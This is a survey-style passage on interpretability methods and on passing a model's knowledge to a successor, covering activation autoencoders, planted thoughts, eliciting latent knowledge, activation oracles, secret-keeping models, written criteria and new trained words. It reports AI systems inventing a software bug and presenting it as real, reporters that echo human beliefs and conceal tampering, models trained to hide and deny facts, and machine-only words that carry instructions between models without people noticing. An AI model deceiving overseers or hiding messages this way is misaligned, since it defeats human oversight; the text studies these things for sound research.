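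### Turning an activation into text and back

A ranked list of single words leaves a reader to guess how they fit together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to produce whole paragraphs instead. It uses an autoencoder, a system that compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. Here the input is an activation, and the compressed version is written in ordinary language.

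The method uses two copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The verbalizer gets a larger reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original, so over time it learns to write descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover more. This training doesn't require anyone to supply correct descriptions of activations, which is the main difference from activation oracles, models that learn to answer questions about activations from examples with known answers.

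The score is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, because without this step the verbalizer produced nonsense. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

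The descriptions therefore lose between a fifth and two-fifths of the variance. The score doesn't measure what that remainder contains or whether it matters. The J-space results give some reason for concern, because a component with 6–7% of a concept's variance controlled nearly all of the model's reports. A description that rebuilds three-quarters of an activation could still miss the part that determines what the model does, though the missing quarter could also make no difference.

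Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one of their descriptions to test whether it had anything to do with the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its state at the end of that line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". In the description, they changed the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. They then rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. This made the model end its line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

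A high score also doesn't guarantee that a person will learn the truth from the text. The reward depends on what the reconstructor can recover, and the reconstructor learns alongside the verbalizer, so in principle the two could settle on a private code. The reward itself doesn't require the text to be intelligible. It stays intelligible because training starts from readable summaries and penalizes the verbalizer for drifting from its earlier style.

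False details in plain English are a more immediate problem. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may wrongly describe it as mentioning a particular king. Such an error might lower the score only slightly, because the king's name still helps the reconstructor identify the dynasty, but it would mislead a human reader. The researchers found that the descriptions are usually right about themes even when they are wrong about specifics, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more often true, so they give more weight to themes and repeated claims. Nanda remains unconvinced that the method reliably detects when a model suspects it is being tested. He gives some weight to its agreement with the J-lens on this, but notes that both methods rely on the structure of the same model's vocabulary.

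The descriptions have already been useful as leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The researchers followed this lead and confirmed it when they found faulty training data in which somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

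### Planted thoughts and privileged access

Both methods let an outsider describe a model's state. It is harder to test whether a model can describe its own state, because researchers rarely know what that state is. In 2025 Jack Lindsey addressed this with concept injection, which plants a known state in the model. He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1, among the best of the models he tried, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials when the pattern was added at the most favourable layer and strength. This is far from dependable, but the model had no clue to the concept in the conversation.

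Gurnee and colleagues got a higher rate with an easier test. They began Sonnet 4.5's answer for it with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name the thought. When they planted a concept in the J-space, the model named it correctly about 54% of the time. The rate fell to 9% when they disabled the 1% of attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) that best relay J-space content. Disabling random heads instead did not lower the rate. With nothing planted, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", which was not quite arbitrary because the lens had shown "elephant" earlier, at a comma in the question.

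Siyuan Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that many supposed demonstrations of introspection don't require a model to have privileged access to its own states. In their experiments on grammar and word prediction, a model's answers to direct questions matched its own underlying probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. *Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check* raises the same objection. The objection applies to any report that a well-read outsider could have guessed, including most of models' unprompted descriptions of their general habits.

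This objection is weaker against planted thoughts. No reader of the conversation could guess "lightning", so a model that reports it must be drawing on its own state. But planting a concept may simply make its word more likely wherever a noun fits, including in the answer to a question about thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues reply that the model did not say "lightning" earlier in its answer, only where it was to name the thought. This rules out the possibility that planting the concept simply makes the model say the word immediately, though the word may not have fit naturally at those earlier points. Lindsey's version is less open to this doubt because the model first had to say that it noticed something, but it also had a lower success rate.

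An outsider with the J-lens can also read the planted word, so the model has an advantage only over people who see just its text. The dispute therefore matters less for a handoff than for the study of minds. Developers who have the predecessor's activations can write the description themselves. Otherwise, they have only its answers and must rely on its access to its own states, which works at best some of the time.

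### From a state to a skill

Even if every one of these descriptions were accurate, the successor would learn that at the end of a certain line Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", but not how to choose a rhyme, when to prefer a surprising one, or how to make the rest of the line lead to it. Each description covers one activation, at one layer and one token, while a skill links thousands of different inputs to suitable states. To describe the skill, someone would have to compare many such descriptions, propose a rule that accounts for them, and test it on new cases. Explaining the Russian answers took that kind of work, even though they were a single bad habit with a single cause.

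Training a model on words about a state can still change its behaviour if it already has the relevant skill. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during unfinished tasks with questions such as what the most honest thing to do would be, and trained it to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's constitution. They never trained it on what to do next in the task. They then tested it without interruption on 27 cases in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up. On a scale where 0 means admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting it as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" now appeared in the J-space before it answered, and when the researchers suppressed these and similar words, the score rose to 0.22. Haiku could already admit to fabricating a bug, and the training made it more likely to consider doing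 so.

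## Eliciting knowledge that a model holds but does not state

The researchers who tested Claude Haiku 4.5 knew there was no bug, so they could tell when it presented an invented one as real. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked what to do when nobody outside the model knows the answer. They use "latent knowledge" to mean, roughly, facts that a model relies on to make its predictions but does not report.

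### The vault, the diamond and the camera

In their example, an AI system operates a vault to protect a diamond. The system contains a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the series whose footage they would rate best. Many of these series are too complicated for a person to follow.

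Suppose under one plan a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage looks fine, so people approve the plan. But to predict that footage reliably, the predictor must somehow represent what happens to the camera, so it has the information people need to reject the plan.

An obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train it on simple scenes where people are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay honest in scenes that people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its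 answer.

Both reporters get every training question right, because the developers chose only scenes in which people's beliefs are correct. Training therefore does not favour the translator. If the people who supply the answers sometimes make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. The two reporters give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and then the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

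Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly explained that it adds by the textbook method. This looks like a small, harmless case of the same thing, since nobody could tell from its correct sums that the explanation was wrong.

### Two proposals and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues tested training methods on paper. One side proposed a method, and the other looked for any situation, however unlikely, in which it would produce a dishonest reporter.

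One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the question wrong, so training penalizes it. But a reporter could instead simulate a more thorough observer who checks all hundred flaws, and it would get every training question right. A sufficiently capable system might still find an attack based on physics that no human understands, and this reporter would miss it.

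Another proposal is to penalize complexity, because the translator should be simpler than the human simulator. The simulator has to model how people reason about the world, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the dictionary can grow with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on people, so for a large enough predictor the simulator becomes simpler than the translator. For example, if the predictor represents the world as atoms or physical fields, the dictionary entry for "how many people are in the room" may be very long.

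Penalizing slow reporters looked more promising, since a translator can reuse the predictor's work, and Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some version would succeed. Their arguments also concern the worst case. They show that a perfect score on checkable questions is weak evidence of honesty on the others, but not that ordinary training usually produces human simulators.

### When the model has no concept of a diamond

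The translator's task depends on how the predictor's concepts relate to ours. A predictor might record what is at every point in space without a separate entry for "inside the vault". This is easy to translate because a short rule can check which points lie inside the walls. Christiano and colleagues worry more about "messy" mismatches, in which the model's concepts are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones and may have no short explanation.

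They suggest that a model able to explain why a protein folds as it does might cost far more to train than a future version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, that could only predict the fold. If so, the cheaper model would have tacit knowledge, a competence it could not articulate, and making it more honest would not help.

The two problems still need different solutions. Christiano and colleagues consider only questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer, and they don't require the model to explain new concepts. In one of their examples, people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while an AI system knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the system is allowed to answer that miasma was present, but it must not give that answer if somebody poisoned the guests instead.

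Such answers may be enough for safety, since people would at least learn about the poisoner. But they would be a poor way to pass on knowledge, because a successor trained on them could discuss miasma correctly for years without learning that viruses exist. Similarly, an honest "no" about the diamond doesn't teach anyone to guard a vault. Eliciting latent knowledge requires a truthful answer to a question someone thought to ask, while articulating a skill requires a statement that a reader can use to do the task.

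### Probes for unstated truth

One way to avoid training a reporter on human judgments is not to use any. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried this with a method called contrast-consistent search:

1. Turn each yes-no question into two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no".
2. Record the model's activation for each statement, then subtract the average for all "yes" statements or all "no" statements. This removes most of the difference that comes from the word itself.
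3. Train a probe, here a simple formula that turns an activation into a probability that the statement is true.

With *p*(yes) and *p*(no) for the probabilities of the two statements, the probe learns by minimizing

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to 1, since exactly one of the statements should be true. A probe could satisfy that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero.

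On ten sets of questions, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one option, averaged 67.2%, and probes trained on the correct answers averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to mislead the models. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% in its own answers, while that of the probe on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is a good example of a model holding more than it states, but the prompts didn't mislead most of the other models.

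The method's weakness is that its formula isn't specific to truth. Any property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair satisfies it, including "a typical person would believe this", so the human simulator also passes this test. The formula also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, though they describe how to decide in principle without labels. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the statements, and that the next most prominent difference may not be the knowledge researchers want.

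In 2023, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" models to make systematic mistakes in certain contexts, for example whenever the name "Bob" appeared. According to the summary in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), probes on the middle layers could often still recover the right answer. So a model can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one. But a probe can only assess statements that somebody else has written, so it can help detect a false handoff note but can't write one.

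### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted facts instead of errors. They trained one kind of model to play Taboo, giving clues to a word such as "gold" without ever saying it. Another kind gave advice suited to a user of one gender but denied knowing the user's gender. A third followed an encoded instruction in its prompt and would not reveal it. The researchers then had a smaller model, the auditor, guess the secret from various kinds of evidence.

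The most successful methods used only the models' text, without examining their internals. The auditor wrote the opening words of the model's answer, or had the model continue the user's side of the conversation, and the model often revealed its secret in the text it added. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time when the secret was the user's gender or the encoded instruction. On Taboo, nearly every method failed when the prompts asked for the word directly. The success rate rose notably when the researchers combined these methods with a request for the word in another language, which suggests that training had suppressed the English word in particular.

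Methods that read activations helped too, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to reveal its secret without representing it internally, which leaves little in the activations to find. In a milder case, the character count appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5's J-space only when somebody asked for it. For a handoff, this suggests recording a predecessor's internal states while it does the work, since they may reveal less when it is only answering questions about the work.

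The researchers also found that their first Taboo models made the internal methods look unrealistically good, because the training was so narrow that it left artificial traces of the secret in the activations. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that skills a model acquires over months of varied training may be even harder to find.

### Asking an oracle about activations

An activation oracle receives another model's activations as part of its prompt, along with a question about them. Unlike a probe, it can give an answer that nobody wrote in advance. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made each oracle by adding an adapter to a copy of the model being studied. They trained each oracle on about a million examples with known answers, such as which instructions the model had received, whether a review was positive, and which words came just before or after the recorded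 activations.

The oracles were then tested on the secret-keeping models, although their training had included no activations from fine-tuned models. The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did at least as well as the best method that used only the model's text. This is progress, but a 21% success rate on the Taboo word is too low to rely on.

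An oracle might also succeed merely by reconstructing the text the other model was reading. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people and then gave the models only a person's name. Oracles for the three open models correctly answered about 14% of questions about details such as that person's favourite food or sport, compared with about 5% for a model without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The answers weren't in the prompt, so the oracles must have picked up some of the knowledge that fine-tuning had added.

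However, the fine-tuned models themselves answered more than 80% of such questions when asked directly, so asking a model that isn't hiding anything may work much better than reading its activations. The wording still matters, because the same models did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased the questions to require a yes or no.

Activation oracles often guess wrong and seldom indicate that they are unsure. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented details and vagueness among their problems. The researchers changed the training in four ways, which made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

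### Blind spots in fine-tuned oracles

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, July 2026) found that oracles got worse when they trained on activations from the model they would have to read. Bersia and Gaintseva trained versions of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with five different words, and trained oracles on the activations of each version. The table gives results for versions that had trained only on the game and cooperated by giving clues.

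| Model whose activations the oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A version hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A version hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The 94% can't be compared directly with Karvonen and colleagues' much lower 21%, because the tests differed. Karvonen and colleagues used another model and asked it outright for its secret, while Bersia and Gaintseva averaged over several kinds of prompt, including requests for clues. The useful comparison is within the table, where an oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" became worse at reading "leaf" in particular. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle favoured "moon" and the "moon" oracle favoured "leaf". The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret, which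 all the oracles read poorly.

The oracle seems to hold the word without stating it. A probe on its late layers identified the hidden word far more often than chance. This evidence is somewhat weak, because a probe might instead detect which fine-tuned version the activations came from, a problem Bersia and Gaintseva raise about their probes on the Taboo models. More convincingly, when they removed the oracle's fine-tuning from a group of middle layers, it assigned the right word a higher probability again.

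A plausible explanation is that traces of "leaf" were present throughout the oracle's training but almost never helped it answer a question, so it learned to ignore them. If so, an oracle trained on a predecessor might be poor at revealing its habits, because it could learn to ignore any disposition that affects everything the predecessor does. Five words in one fairly small model are not much evidence for such a general claim, but they are a good reason to test an oracle trained on a different version before trusting one trained on the predecessor.

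### Describing a change in the weights

An oracle reads the activations from a particular input, so it may miss a behaviour that the input doesn't trigger. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe what fine-tuning had changed in their weights. They made 4,760 variants of a model, each of which worked a certain topic, such as basketball, into its answers only when a particular code was present.

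They then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of these variants. Whichever variant they added it to, the adapter had to make that variant name its own topic. Training minimized

loss = average over variants of −log P(correct description | question, variant + adapter)

On 100 held-out variants, descriptions produced with the adapter scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy. Asking the variants directly, without the adapter, scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. Guessing worked about as well as the adapter if the questions included the code, but an outsider would not normally know it. The adapter also did well with kinds of trigger that were not in its training data.

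In another experiment, each variant had learned from 100 news stories about one invented event, and a new adapter had to make it state the headline. This also worked better than the alternatives. But the adapter trained to name topics was essentially useless for headlines, and vice versa. The adapters had therefore learned something closer to answering one type of question than to describing whatever had changed.

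This method is still the closest of these to what a handoff needs, because it describes a lasting change in the model rather than a passing state. The obstacle is getting training examples. Goel and colleagues wrote each description first and then trained a variant to fit it, but a real predecessor already has its competence, and nobody has a description of that competence to train on.

### Planted secrets and unplanned skills

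The experiments with planted secrets show that a model's silence or denial is poor evidence that it lacks a fact, and that outsiders can sometimes recover the fact. They mostly test knowledge that a model withholds, and withholding is the easiest of the four reasons for silence to overcome. The Taboo player can access its word, which is short and already exists in English. These conditions do not hold for a concept that would first need a new word, or for a procedure that a model can follow but not report.

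Knowing the secret also makes the results easy to grade. In the Taboo experiments, some oracles gave answers close to the hidden word, which the researchers could count as near misses because they knew the target. Someone studying an unfamiliar competence would have no such target, so a near miss would look like a complete answer, and they might not discover the difference until a successor relied on the answer. Natural language autoencoders pose the same problem because the paragraphs they produce mix correct themes with false details.

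In a clue-giving game, telling a successor that the secret word is "leaf" is enough only if it can already give clues, just as naming a habit is enough only if the successor already knows how to carry it out. Otherwise, the successor would also need an explanation of what makes a good clue. There is no answer key for checking that explanation, so the way to test it is to give it to a weak player and see whether the player improves.

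## Turning learned judgement into criteria, explanations and new words

We can also test an explanation of a judgement of quality, such as which stories readers will enjoy, by giving it to a person or model that lacks the skill and checking whether they improve. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that judge a text only by written criteria with models trained on people's choices. If the criteria captured the whole judgement, both should predict people's choices equally well.

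### What written criteria leave out

Spangher and colleagues collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts in seven fields: mathematics, software, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They didn't ask raters for opinions. Instead, they used decisions that people had already made, such as upvotes for a short story, a prize for a research paper, or a maintainer's decision to accept a change to some software. They turned these into 42 prediction tasks and built three predictors for each:

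- A checkable predictor uses only the results of computer programs, such as whether a change to some software makes a failing test pass.
- A statable predictor also uses criteria written in words, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles. A language model scores each text on each criterion.
- A full predictor reads the text itself as well as the scores.

All three train on people's choices, but the checkable and statable predictors learn only how to combine the scores.

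The measure of accuracy is the chance that a predictor ranks a preferred text above one that people passed over, so guessing scores 0.5. For upvotes in a Reddit forum for short stories, the statable predictor scored 0.665 and the full predictor 0.792. The criteria therefore captured this share of the predictable preference:

(statable score − 0.5) / (full score − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

Spangher and colleagues call the missing 43% the articulability gap. Some of it could come from a poor search for criteria, so after running several rounds of automated search they estimated how much more searching could add:

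value still to find ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

Here *G* is the improvement from the latest round, and *μ* is the share of that round's proposals that had never come up before. Biologists use similar reasoning to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If a round improved the score by 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, all later rounds together should add no more than 0.001. This assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria early, so one rare but important criterion could make the estimate too low. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated ceiling was 0.668.

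The full predictor might also have used features that have nothing to do with quality, such as a story's posting time. The researchers searched for these features and corrected for them, which lowered the predictor's score. They estimated the gap for the Reddit stories at 34% to 43%.

Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in software, mathematics, law and journalism, and 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. They captured less in some individual tasks than in the field as a whole, with gaps of up to 26% in mathematics and 28% in software. Jokes were unexpectedly easy to explain. Criteria such as misdirection captured about 85% of the predictable preference in upvotes, although programs could check little of it.

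The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement, though the correlation was moderate (0.46 across 28 tasks). Criteria captured 64% of what made prize-winning papers predictable, but only 58% of what made highly cited ones predictable. In fiction, editors' best-of lists showed no gap. Spangher and colleagues connect this pattern to Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by living in a society, but they did not test this explanation directly.

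To find what the criteria had missed, two people read texts that the full predictor rated highly and the criteria did not. They described what they noticed in ordinary words: clear writing, a twist at the end and novelty. But criteria based on these observations closed almost none of the gap (0.025 at most). As in the bicycle problem, "make it novel" is correct but gives a writer very little to act on.

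When the statable and full predictors disagreed about which of several papers would be cited most, the full predictor was right 4.4 times as often. In stories written by language models, the statable criteria favoured escalating action and dialogue, while the full predictor favoured rhythm, subtext and voice. A developer who rewards a successor for meeting written criteria may therefore push it away from qualities that readers value, though Spangher and colleagues did not train a model this way.

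They warn that the gap measures tacit knowledge only indirectly. It is whatever a trained model predicts and a set of criteria does not, and they reached their interpretation by ruling out other explanations. The gap remained when they tried better prompts, stronger judges and other ways of combining the scores. But no expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an experienced editor might write a better one than an automated search can find. A successor that receives only these criteria will still miss part of the judgement, whether or not that part is tacit in Polanyi's sense.

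### Explaining experts to novices

A model that has studied experts' work may write guidance at least as good as the experts' own. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in mathematics tutoring. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and summarized their response to a pupil's mistake as three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 short conversations that ended in a mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking a probing question and encouraging another attempt.

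The researchers then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, divided them into five groups of 85 to 99, and had each person reply to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' replies fell short, on average, of the experts' replies to the same mistakes.

| Guidance the novices received | Shortfall in points |
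|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

The unrestricted steps did about half a point better than the experts' framework, and the novices who used them scored about as well as the experts. The uncertainty is around 0.7 points either way, so this doesn't establish that the novices had become as good as the experts.

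About four-fifths of the advantage over the framework was in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The eight steps tell a tutor to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, which anyone can do immediately. The framework lists "encourage the student" among ten strategies but doesn't explain when to choose it, so it is closer to a classification than to instructions. Cho and colleagues see the result as support for Polanyi's claim that experts know more than they can tell. The result may also show that a list of options makes poor training material, a problem an expert could fix by rewriting the list.

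Another comparison weakens the claim that GPT-4o had uncovered something hidden. When GPT-4o itself wrote the replies, general advice from a college's web page for tutors worked as well overall as the eight-step kind of guidance drawn from conversations. The guidance from conversations did score 0.4 points higher on usefulness, so it seems to have contained something specific to mathematics. But GPT-4o gave those usefulness ratings itself, and they had a correlation of only 0.54 with experienced tutors' ratings.

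The explainer's ability also matters. Cho and colleagues repeated the test of written replies with Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, and its own guidance did not improve its replies. Haiku may have failed at writing the guidance or at using it. Quan Shi and colleagues separated these two tasks in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, a study presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Its 118 participants first discussed with a model how to solve a problem, then had to carry out the solution without it. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to help people more, but there were clear exceptions. A developer can't assume that the predecessor best at a task will also explain it best.

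### Training a new word

All of this guidance relies on words that the reader already knows. A concept without a name needs something else, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried giving a model a new word for it. A language model represents every word in its vocabulary by an embedding, the vector it looks up when it reads that word. Hewitt and colleagues added one embedding and trained nothing else:

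1. Add a new word to the vocabulary, and start its embedding as a copy of the one for an unrelated word, such as "single".
2. Collect questions, each with one answer that shows the desired property and one ordinary answer.
3. Add "Give me a [new word] answer" to each question, and adjust the new embedding to make the desired answer more probable, both in itself and relative to the ordinary one.

In symbols, with *e* for the new embedding:

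minimize over e: average of L(question with the new word, desired answer, ordinary answer)

The loss *L* is smaller when the model favours the desired answer. Training changes only the new word's embedding, so any effect the word has must come from abilities the model already had.

The researchers trained words for seven properties in a 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, using 700 questions for each, and then asked the model what the words meant. It described the word trained on incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although its training had included no descriptions.

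Such a definition could be a plausible invention. To test it, Hewitt and colleagues put the definition into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how far the model's answers moved towards the training examples:

share of the change = (score with definition − ordinary score) / (score of training examples − ordinary score)

They tested single-word synonyms from the model in the same way. For the longer definitions, they asked Gemma a dozen questions about each word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed Gemma's replies into one instruction.

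| Property of the answers | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The long definitions often worked about as well as the words themselves. The clearest failure was the habit of using "like". Gemma had learned the habit, but its description was not good enough to reproduce it. The habit can be defined in half a sentence, so the problem was Gemma's self-description rather than a shortage of words.

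A poor definition can also score highly. The instruction for wrong answers calls for random strings, misspellings and unfinished sentences. A model that follows it will give very wrong answers, which may explain the 127%, but a random string is a different kind of mistake from a confident false statement. The test measures one property at a time, so it can miss such differences.

Some synonyms worked for no reason a person would recognize. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of an early version of the word for one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" after ordinary questions cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, it listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." The word also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

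Hewitt and colleagues call these words machine-only synonyms. Everyone knows the word "lack", but a person who found it in a handoff note would not guess that it meant "be brief". Ordinary English can therefore carry an instruction from one model to another without people noticing. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so the effect may be weaker between less closely related models.

### Chess ideas without names

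To train a new word, researchers must already know which property they want. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that nobody had identified. They studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues had already found many human chess concepts in its internal representations, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that human players lack.

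Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers took one that it preferred and others that it rejected, and looked for a direction *v* in its activations that was at least as strong at every step of the preferred line:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t), for every step t

Here *z⁺* and *z⁻* are the activations for the preferred and rejected lines. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Among the directions that fit, the researchers favoured those that use few of the network's units, to leave out irrelevant information. To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero ranked different moves as best.

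Most candidates were useless, so Schut and colleagues tested whether each one could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to match the final version's choices in some of those positions, then tested it on others. The student learned more from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could represent them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games, which suggested they were not new.

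In one of the remaining examples, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, and only then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later allowed White to give up its queen for a lasting advantage. In another position illustrating the same concept, the plan involves a quiet queen move and, eventually, an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues roughly describe what the two plans share, but acknowledge that the exact connection is unclear.

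The researchers used puzzles to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers didn't tell them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
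|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they chose AlphaZero's move 13 times out of 52 at first and 24 times out of 51 afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2.

Four people are too few for firm conclusions, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and the grandmasters may just have learned to look for surprising moves. In the test on the earlier version of AlphaZero, some students trained on random positions to control for general improvement, but no grandmaster did the same. The results show that top players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves from a few examples, but they are weaker evidence that the players learned the particular concepts.

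### When examples work better than definitions

A definition works only if the learner can connect its words to the right cases. Examples show the cases directly, and the learner works out what they have in common. Examples helped the grandmasters with ideas that nobody could define precisely, and they helped the full predictor find qualities in stories that 144 criteria did not capture.

The same thing happened when Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers that Gemini would consider more probable than a reference answer. People can describe this property, but the description doesn't help Gemma, which has no access to Gemini's probabilities. Through the trained word, Gemma learned something about Gemini's preferences that it couldn't have learned from any available description. It produced such answers 67% of the time with the word, compared with 28% with five examples in its prompt.

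A few examples are often not enough. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, every group of novice tutors saw the same three conversations with expert replies, and the group given no explanation did worst. GPT-4o's guidance was unreliable when it had only one to three conversations to learn from. Ten examples in a prompt taught Gemini 2.5 Pro most of the simple properties but were not enough for the much smaller Gemma. The grandmasters needed only four puzzles per concept, but they already understood chess better than almost anyone. How much a learner gets from a set of examples depends on what they already know, so a successor with different training may draw a different lesson from the same set.

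Written guidance is also easier to correct. A teacher who thinks the eight tutoring steps call for too much praise can delete one before anyone uses them. An unwanted lesson in a large collection of examples is harder to remove because someone has to notice it first. Spangher and colleagues had to check their texts for signals such as length, automated notices and signatures, any of which the full predictor could have relied on instead of quality.

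## Notes and documents written for a successor

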